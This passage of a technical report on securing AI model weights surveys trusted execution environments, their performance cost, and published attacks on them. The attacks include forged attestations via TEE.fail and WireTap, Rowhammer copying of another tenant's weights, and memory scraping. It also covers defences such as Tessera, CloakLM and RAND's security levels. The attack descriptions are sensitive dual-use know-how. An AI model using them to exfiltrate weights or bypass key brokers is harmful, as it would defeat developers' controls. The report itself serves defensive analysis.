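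The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, aims only to reduce access to a TEE until an attack is no longer "economically or logically viable", in a definition that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote. Regulation 116 has a similar aim for cars, where the thief gains at most the price of the car. Leading models cost so much more than a car that even a very expensive attack can be worthwhile.

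### Chips with and without their own protection

The weights also need protection on the accelerators, but NVIDIA appeared to be the only maker with confidential computing built into its accelerators, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, an explainer elsiejang1 wrote around the start of 2026. The H100 was the first GPU to have it, in July 2023.

| Accelerator | Protection at that time |
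|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | TEE on the chip, with access controls on its memory |
| NVIDIA Blackwell | TEE on the chip, and encrypted traffic between GPUs |
| AMD Instinct | No TEE on the chip, but an encrypted link to the main processor's TEE |
| Google TPU | Secure start-up, but no memory encryption on the chip |
| AWS Trainium and Inferentia | Isolation by Amazon's cloud system, but no memory encryption on the chip |

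According to the H100 entry, weights sit unencrypted in the GPU's memory, and the chip restricts who can read them. This contradicts Corvex's marketing claim that its product keeps weights encrypted in GPU memory.

These differences matter because developers use several kinds of chip. Anthropic, for example, trains and runs its models on Trainium, TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs. Such a developer can keep its most sensitive weights on the best-protected chips, which leaves other hardware unused, or it can accept that a thief will target the least protected machine, much as Dutch car thieves turned to cars without immobilisers.

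### The cost in speed

If protection made models much slower, few developers would use it. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the slowdown on a machine with eight B200 GPUs. They ran each workload with protection on and off, using the same GPUs and disks.

| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Answering on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
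| Answering on one GPU, adapted software | Under 1% |
| Answering on four GPUs, adapted software | About 1.5% |
| Answering on eight GPUs, adapted software | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The models differ between some rows, so only the comparison within each row is strictly controlled. But the difference between the first two rows is far too large for the choice of model to explain. The protected chip does arithmetic as fast as an unprotected one. The slowdown comes from communication, because the processor and the GPU have to encrypt what they send each other.

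A single instruction from the processor to the GPU took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In one test, a language model with 9 billion weights needed about 185 such instructions for each step, in which it produced one token for each of eight requests. The extra time per step should therefore be

185 × (15.7 − 3.45) µs ≈ 2.3 ms.

An unprotected step took 4.5 milliseconds and a protected one 6.8, which matches the calculation. The remedy is to send the GPU many instructions in one bundle and let it start the next step while the processor is still collecting the last result. Software for running models did not yet do all of this by default under protection, so a developer who turns protection on without making these changes may lose a third of the machine's speed.

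Encrypting traffic between GPUs slows a model down, and better software cannot remove this slowdown. It is greatest while the model reads the prompt, so it affects short answers most. With eight GPUs, the slowdown was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048.

Loading is much slower too. In one measurement, data moved from the processor to the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes a second with protection and 51.6 without. At those rates, filling the 183 gigabytes of usable memory on a B200 would take 52 seconds with protection and 3.5 seconds without. Another test reached about 10 gigabytes a second with protection, which would cut the protected load time to 18 seconds. Either delay is tolerable for a machine that then runs for days.

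Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing and benefits from a low figure, although they report that NVIDIA independently found a similarly small loss. They tested only one machine and did not measure how long attestation takes or how secure the protection is. Eight B200s have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, but a trillion weights at two bytes each need 2 terabytes. A model of that size would have to use a coarser number format or several machines, and protection blocks the fastest route for data between machines. For models that fit on one machine, speed is no longer a good reason to leave the weights unprotected.

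### Services in use and services announced

Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Model Vault's confidential computing option went live on 16 September 2026 at no extra charge. It runs Cohere's models on a dedicated deployment for each customer, with NVIDIA GPUs and either Intel or AMD processors. Its main purpose is to protect the customer's data from the cloud company and from Cohere, so the customer does the checking, using an attestation report that comes with every answer. Under WCM, the broker checks on the developer's behalf. The same isolation should hide Cohere's weights from the cloud company. Cohere plans to publish the software that serves the models so that outside auditors can confirm that it does not leak data, but had not done so at launch.

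Other companies sell protection for the weights themselves. On 12 March 2026, Corvex launched Secure Model Weights for models that run on other companies' infrastructure. Fortanix offers attested key release for Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many machines. Frontier Research's *Fortanix Makes Kubernetes AI Earn Its Keys. The Trust Perimeter Just Moved* (2026) notes that Fortanix describes the product as available now, but that Cisco's validation of it covers a single machine and is still a public preview. Spectro Cloud sells software that keeps GPU machines in the state that Fortanix's attestation requires. Without this software, a routine change could presumably make an authorised machine fail the check, just as a software update could lock out the owner of a model bound by a clock fingerprint.

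NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, a version for leading AI developers, on 21 October 2026, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). It lets them run models on dedicated servers owned by cloud companies or other businesses while protecting both the model and the data.

A launch does not show that anyone trusts the product with weights worth hundreds of millions of dollars. WCM is at an earlier stage, since OPAQUE has released only a preview and reported its own trial runs. Anthropic helped write a detailed design for such a system in 2025, but the paper does not report that Anthropic runs its own models this way.

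## Forged proof of authorised hardware

Anyone who obtains a processor's attestation key can impersonate that processor to a key broker, just as a device loaded with a secret copied from a car key can answer the car's challenge. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack they had used to extract attestation keys from Intel server processors with cheap equipment. They presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. The attack exploits a trade-off that chipmakers accepted when they extended TEEs from PCs to servers.

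### Encryption that repeats itself

Someone who taps the connection between a processor and its memory chips sees only ciphertext, the encrypted form of a TEE's data. On current server processors, the encryption is deterministic. If *k* is the encryption key, *a* a memory address and *x* a 16-byte block of data, the ciphertext is

C = E_k(*a*, *x*).

Nothing else enters the calculation, so the same data at the same address gives the same ciphertext until the key changes.

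An observer can therefore learn some of the data without breaking the cipher. Suppose a program stores a yes-or-no answer at a fixed address. Only two ciphertexts ever appear there, and once the observer knows which one means "yes", they can read the answer. Intel's technical paper on memory protection (2026) calls this building a dictionary. No dictionary could cover a block of 16 random bytes, which has 2¹²⁸ possible values, but software often processes a long secret in small pieces that each have few possible values.

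The cipher is AES, the standard that Verdult and colleagues recommended to carmakers. TEE.fail exploits how manufacturers used AES and does not break the cipher itself. The DST80 car keys had the same kind of weakness.

Intel's older TEE for PCs, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), did not have this weakness. Its encryption included a value *n* that changed with every write,

C = E_k(*a*, *n*, *x*),

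so repeated data looked different each time. The processor also had to detect anyone tampering with the memory or putting old data back. For this it kept a tree of counters, with the top level on the chip and the rest in ordinary memory. Checking one piece of data could mean fetching several levels of the tree, which slowed programs down.

Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2021), in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, explain why Intel gave up the tree on servers. SGX had started out protecting small secrets, such as those of a password manager, but customers now wanted to put whole applications inside it. The researchers behind TEE.fail describe this as a move from 512 megabytes of protected memory to 1 terabyte, which is 2,048 times as much. In Intel's design, each extra level of the tree multiplied the protected memory by eight. Since

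8³ = 512 and 8⁴ = 4,096,

the larger memory would have needed four more levels, each taking up storage and adding reads. The alternative was to enlarge the counter storage on the chip about 2,000-fold.

Large AI models need the extra memory too, because 512 megabytes hold only about 250 million weights at two bytes each. The compromise that made TEEs more vulnerable to physical attack also gave them enough memory to be useful for such models.

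Intel acknowledged the new scheme's limits in March 2021, more than four years before TEE.fail. According to Johnson and colleagues, the scheme protects the secrecy of data only against a physical attacker who sees the ciphertext once, and not one who watches it change. It offers no protection against someone who physically alters the memory or replays old contents. The TEE.fail researchers showed how little the known weakness cost to exploit and how much an attacker could gain.

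### Attestation keys for under $1,000

Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* that their equipment, mostly bought second-hand, cost less than $1,000 and that a hobbyist could assemble it. Earlier work had put the cost of observing a server's memory at around $170,000. Companies running services on TEEs had often cited the expense and the need for a carefully controlled laboratory as reasons not to worry about such attacks.

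The attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system, both of which the server's owner has. The $1,000 does not include the server or the expertise needed to develop the attack, but the hardest work has to be done only once, as with the immobiliser units that Wouters and colleagues took apart. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, puts the time needed at about 15 minutes.

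On Intel machines, the researchers obtained the key that a processor uses to certify its attestation keys. With it they could create new attestation keys and sign any statement, on any computer. This worked for SGX and for Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), Intel's newer TEE, which protects a whole virtual machine instead of a single program. The machines had all of Intel's security updates, so a verifier could not have rejected them for outdated software.

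In one test, the researchers forged an attestation with nonsensical software fingerprints, and Intel's standard check still gave it the highest rating, "UpToDate". The check tests whether a genuine, updated machine signed the attestation, and the customer decides which fingerprints to accept. A key broker with a list of approved software would have rejected this forgery, but it could not have rejected one that contained an approved fingerprint.

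On AMD processors, the researchers recovered only a signing key belonging to a program inside the protected virtual machine, so they did not forge an attestation. AMD's newest server chips had a feature called Ciphertext Hiding, which keeps other software on the machine from seeing a TEE's encrypted memory, but it did not prevent the attack because it does not block equipment attached to the memory itself. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, notes that Intel's TEEs hold their attestation keys in main memory, so an attacker who can read that memory can also forge attestations.

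### A borrowed attestation from NVIDIA

Chuang and colleagues took a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer and presented it as if it came from their own, without extracting a key from an NVIDIA chip.

They used this to run a service for programmers' notebooks and a front end for a language model without any TEE protection, and both passed NVIDIA's check. Both applications relied on dstack, a software kit from Phala Network, and the researchers concluded that every application relying on dstack lost TDX's guarantees.

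The borrowed attestation worked because a verifier depends on the main processor to show that the GPU belongs to the same protected machine. The researchers, quoted in SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, call the protected virtual machine the "trust anchor" for NVIDIA's confidential computing. Once they could forge the processor's attestation, the verifier had no reliable way to tell whether the GPU belonged to the computer that presented its response, which is the same weakness a thief exploits by relaying a car key's response.

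The danger is that an owner would send weights to an unprotected machine, believing it was protected. The forgery did not let the researchers read the memory of a protected GPU, and weights already running on a genuine machine were no more exposed than before.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two similar attacks had become public about a month earlier. All three require physical access to the server.

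| Attack | Type of memory | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Attestation key for Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to memory protected by Intel SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys for Intel SGX and TDX, and a program's signing key on AMD's SEV-SNP |

WireTap also came from Georgia Tech and Purdue, and it too works by observation alone. According to the Ritual employee's review, it took less than 45 minutes. It affected only servers with DDR4, the older type of memory, so an owner could have avoided it by buying newer machines. TEE.fail removed that option by extending the method to DDR5. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 among the affected platforms.

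Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interferes with memory instead of just observing it. Its equipment redirects the processor's memory requests, which allows "corruption or replay of encrypted memory", the researchers told The Hacker News (2025). Intel and AMD had already issued software fixes for BadRAM, a related attack that the same team published in 2024. Those fixes look for misdirected addresses when the server starts, but Battering RAM's equipment doesn't start redirecting requests until later.

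KU Leuven says that the attack leaves no trace, and names maintenance staff and government surveillance programmes as possible sources of physical access.

### From a forged attestation to a model's weights

None of these researchers stole a model's weights or deceived a key broker protecting them. TEE.fail's implications for weights are therefore inferred, though the inference takes few steps.

Under the Weight Custody Manifest, the signature stops a thief from swapping the transport key in a genuine machine's attestation. But a thief who has the attestation key can forge a whole attestation, with an approved fingerprint and their own transport key. The signature would be valid and the challenge fresh. Unless the broker made some further check, it would then send the decryption key in a form the thief could open on an unprotected computer.

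WireTap came closest to demonstrating this attack. Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its users' data confidential, relies on a master secret that its machines share inside TEEs. The researchers joined its test network with a forged attestation and obtained this secret, from which the network's encryption derives. Although this was only a test network, it released the secret on the basis of an attestation, as a key broker does.

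To steal the weights, an attacker would also need a copy of the encrypted file and a way to reach the broker. An outsider might find either difficult to get, but a customer who runs the model on its own premises already has both.

The thief can use an attestation key from a machine that has never held the model. If the broker accepts any genuine Intel processor with current updates, the thief can buy one and extract its key at home. Sakurai points out that Intel's certificates tie each attestation key to the identity number of one chip, so every forgery made with a stolen key carries that chip's number. A Toyota immobiliser unit, by contrast, contained constants that also worked for other cars. A broker that accepts only listed chips would reject a chip the thief had bought, and Intel or the broker could block a chip once they knew its key had leaked. But they might not find out until after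 the broker had released the decryption key.

Governments and large criminal groups could already afford the equipment at $170,000, which is about 0.2% of the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. For the most valuable models, the fall in price to $1,000 therefore matters less than it seems. It mostly adds attackers who could not afford the old price, such as a dishonest employee of the customer. The equipment is now in the same price range as a relay for car keys.

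### What the chipmakers promised

Intel and AMD did not dispute the results, but said that their products were not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind. Intel's notice says that TEE.fail "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement". AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that, for the same reason, the company does not plan any mitigations.

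Their position is defensible for a server in a large cloud company's data centre, where guards and access controls keep strangers away from the machines. The technical documents also support it, since Intel had published the limits of its memory encryption in 2021.

Other descriptions were less careful. An Intel white paper on TDX says that the technology helps secure data from "most software-based attacks and many hardware-based attacks", and that customers can exclude the cloud platform's operators from what they have to trust. Customers still have to trust the operator not to tamper with the memory or let anyone else do so, but a buyer could easily conclude from the paper that the operator's honesty no longer matters.

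Chuang and colleagues reply that many customers use TEEs so that they don't have to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with their own server if it presents a valid attestation. One of the researchers' examples is BuilderNet, a service that uses TDX to assemble transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars a month. They showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. Ritual's employee specifies in the review that this demonstration used a non-production copy.

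Intel and AMD are right that they did not promise protection from someone with equipment attached to the memory, but their customers built systems that need it. OPAQUE's manifest, like those blockchain networks, needs that protection when the customer owns the server.

The networks changed their practice even though the chipmakers did not. According to the same review, every network that published a response either already had some control beyond attestation or added one afterwards, and none said it would stay open to anyone with just a valid attestation. These companies had commercial reasons to stay open, so their responses are better evidence of how seriously to take the attack than any vendor's statement. The Hacker News (2025) reported when TEE.fail came out that there was no evidence of criminal use.

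### Forgeries without physical access

AMD's attestations have also had flaws, some of which an attacker can exploit through software alone. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, an attack presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. It lets a malicious cloud company read and change the memory of a supposedly protected virtual machine, and forge the attestation that should reveal the tampering. The researchers reported that it worked every time. The attacker needs control of the host machine's software, but not access to the hardware or a program inside the victim's virtual machine.

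*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) goes further with an attack on EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors. The attack used software flaws to extract the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. These keys change when the processor's protected software is updated, which would normally make a stolen key obsolete, but someone with the underlying secret could presumably calculate the new keys too.

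These attacks weaken the argument that guards are enough protection. Guards keep out a stranger with measuring equipment, but an attacker who has taken over the host's software may be working from another country.

The manufacturer is another possible source of forgeries. Johnson and colleagues explain that Intel keeps a copy of each processor's root key for attestation, because it needs the copy to work out the chip's other keys and issue certificates for them. Someone who obtained those copies could imitate many machines without touching any of them. Ritual's employee suggests in the review that a government could compel a chipmaker to hand over such keys, but calls the idea speculative and gives no example of it happening. Still, if a foreign government wants the weights, the country where the chipmaker stores its keys may matter as much to their owner as the chip's design.

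### Fixes and new processors

Firmware flaws can be repaired. In September 2026, The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) and related coverage listed AMD's fixes for two other weaknesses in SEV-SNP, Mior and Skyfall. AMD had dated the first fixes 12 August and planned to give server makers further updates in November and December. Customers get the updates from their server's manufacturer, which can add to the delay.

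Deterministic encryption is harder to change because it is built into the processor. Intel has told the TEE.fail researchers that it cannot alter the memory encryption of existing chips with an update. An affected server will therefore stay vulnerable for as long as anyone uses it, like a car whose transponder uses a broken cipher.

Software can reduce the risk by mixing random bits into the data. If a program adds *r* random bits to a block, an observer's dictionary has to be 2^*r* times as large. Intel warns that adding random bits once only enlarges the dictionary, and that adding fresh ones at every write protects better but takes up more memory. Filling half of each block with random bits would halve the space left for data, which may be acceptable for a few keys but hardly for terabytes of weights. The defence would also have to cover Intel's own attestation software, which the owner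 of a model cannot rewrite.

Some Intel processors have a stronger setting, Cryptographic Integrity, which stores a check value with each piece of data to detect tampering, but it doesn't solve the problem either. Intel's April 2026 paper rates the setting's protection of secrecy against physical attack as "partial", the same as without it, and lists no protection against physical replay of old data.

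That second gap may be relevant to DDRop, a hardware attack on Intel's and AMD's TEEs that researchers disclosed in September 2026. The attack makes the memory silently discard some of what the processor writes, so the old data stays in place, which has much the same effect as a replay.

It is not yet clear whether new processors will prevent these forgeries. AMD was shipping its Venice server chips by July 2026, according to xpu.pub's *AMD Scales Epyc 9006 “Venice” to 256 Cores* (2026). Intel's next server processor, Diamond Rapids, is due in 2027 and has a memory encryption engine, according to ServeTheHome, but the processors that TEE.fail defeated had one too. Protection depends on whether the processor encrypts the same data differently each time it is written. In September 2026, after Venice had gone on sale, Sakurai judged it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix and proposed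 that verifiers check which organisation has custody of a machine as well as the machine's attestation.

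## Reading weights from memory while the model runs

A thief who can read an authorised machine's memory while it runs the model does not need to deceive a key broker, because the machine has already decrypted the weights. The difficulty of the theft depends largely on where in the machine the decryption happens.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

A thief could not read usable weights from memory if the machine never decrypted them. Homomorphic encryption could in principle let a model run while its weights stay encrypted, and it has become much faster. In *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), BERT-Base, a small language model, ran in 24.6 seconds on one A100 GPU, compared with 602 seconds reported for an earlier system. In the same paper, Llama-3-8B, Meta's model with 8 billion weights, took 25.3 seconds on eight H100 GPUs to process an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens, before producing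 any of the answer.

Without encryption, one H100 should need something like ten milliseconds for the same prompt. The weights take up 16 gigabytes, which the chip can read from its memory in about five milliseconds, and the arithmetic adds a few more at most. In GPU time, the encrypted version therefore costs roughly

8 × 25.3 s ÷ 0.01 s ≈ 20,000

times as much. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model that used a trillion weights for every token would take 53 minutes to read this short prompt on the same GPUs, even supposing that it fitted on them.

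Even then, the weights would be readable. You et al. encrypt only the user's prompt, which the GPUs multiply by unencrypted weights. *AEGIS* (2026), which describes a similar system, treats this as the normal arrangement. The aim is to hide the prompt from the company that runs the model. The system in *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) is also meant to hide the weights from the user, but they stay on the company's server, where an intruder could still find them in readable form.

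Encrypting the weights as well would mean multiplying encrypted numbers together throughout the model, which *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* describes as requiring substantially more computation. The answers would also be encrypted, so someone with the key would have to decrypt each one. For large models, then, the machine still has to decrypt the weights.

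### Which part of the machine decrypts

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare two ways to hide the decrypted weights from a server's administrators when the accelerator has its own TEE.

In the first, the main processor decrypts the weights inside its TEE, encrypts them again and sends them to the accelerator. The weights are then readable on both the processor and the accelerator, and a flaw in either could let a thief steal them. The Weight Custody Manifest works this way when the serving software decrypts the weights in the processor's TEE.

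In the second design, only the accelerator can obtain the key. The processor passes on data it cannot read, so its software does not have to run in a TEE. This keeps readable weights out of the processor's memory, which researchers have tapped to obtain attestation keys. The accelerator must be able to prove its identity to the key broker and decrypt the weights itself.

If the accelerator has no TEE, the owner has to extend the processor's protection to cover it, or else leave the weights exposed.

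### A device with one shared memory

On many small devices, such as phones and the computers in robots, the processor and the accelerator share the same memory chips. In *TESSERA*, Naskar (2026) read model weights from this shared memory on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a compact NVIDIA computer. The attack required administrator's rights on the device but no software flaw or special equipment, so it cost almost nothing beyond the device itself. It recovered every byte of the weights of three small models, two for images (ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2) and one for language (DistilBERT-Tiny).

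The test used no confidential computing, and the weights in memory were unencrypted. It therefore showed only that a normal installation does not protect the weights from its own administrator, who on such a device is often the customer. The models were also tiny. ResNet-18 takes up 46.8 megabytes, about one forty-thousandth of the space that a trillion weights need.

Naskar proposes a chip design, also called Tessera, that would decrypt weights only on their way into the accelerator:

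1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own private key, which no software can read.
2. The developer encrypts the weights with a random 256-bit key. The developer then packs that key together with a fingerprint of the approved application's certificate, and encrypts the package so that only the customer's chip can open it.
3. When the application loads the model, a secure part of the chip opens the package and checks the application. It then hands the key directly to a decryption engine that sits between the memory and the accelerator.
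4. As the accelerator fetches weights, the engine decrypts them 64 bytes at a time. The readable weights go into a small memory inside the accelerator, which the processor is not allowed to read.
5. Before another program can use the accelerator, the hardware erases both the weights and the key.

An administrator who read the shared memory would then find only encrypted weights. Unlike the Weight Custody Manifest, the design has no key broker, which suits a device that is often offline. But after sending the package, the developer can no longer refuse to let the model run.

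Decryption normally adds a delay, because the chip has to wait for the data before it can start. Tessera avoids most of the wait by using AES to generate a stream of random-looking bits that depends on where the data is stored. If *C* is the encrypted data, *k* the key, *n* a number chosen for the model and *a* the data's address, the weights are

M = C ⊕ AES_k(*n*, *a*),

where ⊕ flips each bit of *C* for which the stream has a 1. The engine knows *k*, *n* and *a* before the data arrives, so it can prepare the stream while the memory is still responding. On the Xavier, Naskar measured 43.2 nanoseconds for a memory access and 16.8 for the encryption step. Doing one after the other would leave

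43.2 ÷ (43.2 + 16.8) = 72%

of the normal speed. Doing them together leaves only the final ⊕, which takes 2 clock cycles for every 128 cycles of data. The speed is then 128 ÷ 130, or about 98.5% of normal.

Only the two delays were measured, on existing machines that did the encryption in software. The 98.5% is a projection, since nobody has yet made the chip, and the calculation leaves out complications such as several parts of the device competing for the memory. Naskar also calculates that memory encryption of the kind AMD and Intel sell would have to fetch up to 32 times as much data, assuming it decrypts whole 4,096-byte pages. That comparison looks too favourable to Tessera, because the Intel encryption that TEE.fail exploited works on 16-byte blocks.

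The design has acknowledged gaps. It hides the weights but does not detect changes to them, so someone who can write to the memory could make the model less accurate or cause specific mistakes. Naskar calls this the most urgent problem to solve before anyone builds the chip. The threat model excludes side channels, deliberately induced faults and attacks that open up the chip. The rule that keeps the processor out of the accelerator's memory also depends on trusted firmware to set it up correctly.

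Giving every chip its own private key avoids the mistake that let researchers read widely shared secrets from a Toyota immobiliser unit. This helps less for a widely sold model, because every customer's device decrypts the same weights, so a thief needs to extract them from only one device.

### Another user on the same graphics card

Cloud companies often let several customers share a GPU, and the hardware and its driver are supposed to keep each customer's data separate. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) broke this separation on an RTX A6000, a workstation card that some cloud companies also rent out. Their attack uses Rowhammer, in which accessing one row of memory cells very frequently disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows and changes the bits stored there.

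The attacker only needed to run an ordinary program, without administrator rights, on the same card as the victim. Finding a usable weak spot in the card's memory took about three hours. The attack then took less than 20 seconds and gave the attacker's program access to all of the card's memory. Copying the weights of another user's language model, about 16 gigabytes, took a minute and a half. The researchers do not estimate the attack's cost, but it required no equipment beyond shared access to the card.

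They then took about 15 more minutes to identify the model's family by comparing statistics of the copied weights with those of known models. They tested Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, including versions that others had trained further. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, every version scored at least 0.97 against its own family. The margin was sometimes narrow, since the Mistral models also scored 0.94 against Llama 2. The researchers could make these comparisons because all four families are public. They would have no reference for a secret model built from scratch.

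Lin and colleagues did not run the copied weights as a working model and left that to future research. They showed that the same attack could give someone control of the whole computer, including its main processor.

Lin and colleagues ran the attack without confidential computing, which the A6000, an older card than the H100, does not offer. They list the attack's effect on a GPU with confidential computing on as "Unknown". Error-correcting memory, which detects and repairs changed bits, was also off, and they report that the attack does not work when it is on. Turning it on slows the card by up to 10% and takes up about 6% of its memory, and they found two cloud companies that rented out such cards with it off by default. They warn that error correction may not stop every future version of the attack, because attacks on ordinary computer memory have sometimes changed more bits at once than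 it can handle.

The researchers produced the memory errors on only one card. Large AI servers mostly use a different type of memory, and nobody had demonstrated the effect on that type when they wrote, although NVIDIA has said that several generations of its GPUs may be affected. Owners of valuable models should take two simple precautions: not sharing a card with strangers and keeping error correction on.

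### Hiding the order of the weights

*CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) reports that even the H100 keeps readable weights in its memory, because encrypting them there would slow down every calculation. The paper instead proposes making a copy of the memory hard to use.

Software for running models normally stores each layer's weights in long, unbroken stretches, in the order the model uses them. A thief with a raw copy of the memory can therefore work out where each layer begins and ends. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters their weights across the memory in 2-megabyte pages. The authorised software keeps a map of where everything is. CloakLM also fills the spare capacity of the connection between the processor and the GPU, which slows down anyone copying the memory over that connection.

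Jain and colleagues tested this on L40S graphics cards, without confidential computing. They took raw copies of the cards' memory, as an attacker outside the serving software might, and tried to put the weights back in order. They assumed the attacker knew the model's architecture and had one correct answer to check against. Without CloakLM, they reconstructed up to 11 gigabytes in about eight hours, less than the roughly 16 gigabytes of the complete Llama 3.1 8B. With CloakLM, they could not reconstruct even 64 megabytes in the same time.

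The arithmetic explains the difference. Sixty-four megabytes make 32 pages, which can stand in

32! ≈ 2.6 × 10³⁵

different orders. However, that number protects the model only against someone who tries the orders one after another, which is how the researchers' test worked. The pages themselves are not encrypted, and every weight in them is still correct. The same caution applies here as to the locks built into a model's weights.

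A second test simulated a device that reads the data passing over the connection while the model loads. Without the defence, the simulated attacker reconstructed a small image classifier perfectly. When the defence shuffled the layers, the reconstruction's accuracy fell from about 90% to 50%, no better than guessing between the classifier's two categories.

The defence added little overhead and did not slow the model's answers. Filling the connection added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte, and scattering the pages took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. With the defence in place, copying 48 gigabytes over the connection took more than eight minutes instead of 45 seconds. A thief could wait that long, so most of the protection has to come from scattering the pages.

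Jain and colleagues describe their goal for CloakLM as "cost imposition, not secrecy". It does not protect against someone who controls the server's operating system or can read the map. Jain and colleagues also exclude attackers who gain extra privileges through software, so their results do not show how CloakLM would fare against GPUBreach.

Part of the case for CloakLM is the claim that confidential computing slows inference by 10–20% and that this keeps most companies from using it. Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 3% or less on newer GPUs once the software was adapted, which weakens that argument. CloakLM makes most sense on GPUs without confidential computing, or as an extra obstacle on GPUs that have it.

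### What the tests covered

| Test | Hardware | Confidential computing | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naskar | Jetson AGX Xavier | Not in use | Administrator's rights | Exact weights of three small models |
| Lin and colleagues | RTX A6000, error correction off | Off | An ordinary program on the same card | Copy of another user's weights, and the model's family |
| Jain and colleagues, before adding their defence | L40S | Not in use | Raw copy of the card's memory | Up to 11 gigabytes put back in order |

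None of these attackers targeted a server with confidential computing switched on in both the processor and the GPU. On such a server, an administrator cannot simply read the memory the way Naskar did, and other customers' programs should not be able to reach it. These tests therefore do not show that weights on an H100 or B200 server with these protections are equally easy to copy. Jain and colleagues argue that someone with physical access could still read the unencrypted weights from a protected GPU's memory, but they did not attempt it. That memory sits in the same package as the GPU chip, which makes it harder to tap than the removable modules that TEE.fail targeted.

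Weights can also leak through electromagnetic radiation. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extracted weights from a two-layer network with a probe held close to the chip. In exploratory tests, they also detected some leakage from a language model at a distance of one metre, through glass.

### Models built into a chip

A more drastic solution is to keep the weights out of changeable memory altogether. The Canadian company Taalas makes chips that each run a single model, with the weights built into the circuits at the factory. Its first chip, HC1, contains Llama 3.1 8B. According to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, HC1 is a technology demonstrator that runs at almost 17,000 tokens a second, nearly ten times as fast as earlier hardware. *Ankhdjet* (2026) reports that the weights are in read-only memory, and that switching to another model changes only two of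 the masks, the stencils from which the factory prints the chip's layers.

AMD (2026) announced in August that it had agreed to buy Taalas, subject to regulatory approval, and planned to use Taalas's technology alongside its own GPUs. The two companies promote the technology for speed and efficiency, not as protection against theft.

Building the weights into the chip does change what a thief can take. The customer receives no file of weights, encrypted or otherwise, so a thief can't copy one over a network or steal a key to decrypt it. But the chip is a complete, working model. Unless the maker adds some check, anyone who steals the board can plug it in and use it, as with a car that has no immobiliser. Each stolen board gives the thief only one copy of the model, running at the speed of one board, which limits the loss.

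To get a portable copy, the thief would have to read the weights out of the circuits. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) estimates that this would take over $50,000 in specialised equipment, compared with $2,000 for copying weights from an ordinary device. The estimate is for a proposed chip that exists only in simulations and a partial prototype, and nobody has tested it by attempting an extraction. Li also acknowledges that the design is open to side-channel attacks. A cost of $50,000 might deter someone from copying a small model that anyone can download, but it would not deter a competitor from copying a model as expensive to train as GPT-4, which reportedly cost $78 million, more than a thousand times as much.

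The developer still keeps the original file, and the factory has to receive the weights in some form to make the masks, so both copies need protecting as before.

Size is another obstacle. HC1 holds 8 billion weights, so a model with a trillion weights would need about 125 chips, and the owner would have to replace all of them to install a new version.

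## What binding is worth against attackers of different strength

Forged attestations and memory-reading attacks threaten a model only if someone who wants its weights can carry them out. Few defences work equally well against an amateur and an intelligence agency, so RAND's 2024 report divided attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and described the security needed to stop each class. The report drew on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government.

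### RAND's five security levels

Each level includes everything required at the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Hardware | Premises | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights | An ordinary cloud company's data centre | Basic training, and perhaps one security specialist |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, with keys in a key management system | Guards, and a log of visitors | Regular training, and specialists always available |
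| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Separate devices for the weights | Guarded or locked at all times, with searches for intruders and hidden devices | Background checks for all, and at least two dozen security staff |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups on standard operations | Confidential computing, and a physical limit on outgoing data | No entry for one or two people without further approval, and no phones | About 100 security staff |
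| SL5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | A completely isolated network | Supervision of everyone who enters | Personal protection for people who handle sensitive material |

RAND expects each of its first four security levels (SL1 to SL4) to stop the attackers it is designed for in most cases. It says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so, and in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet build one.

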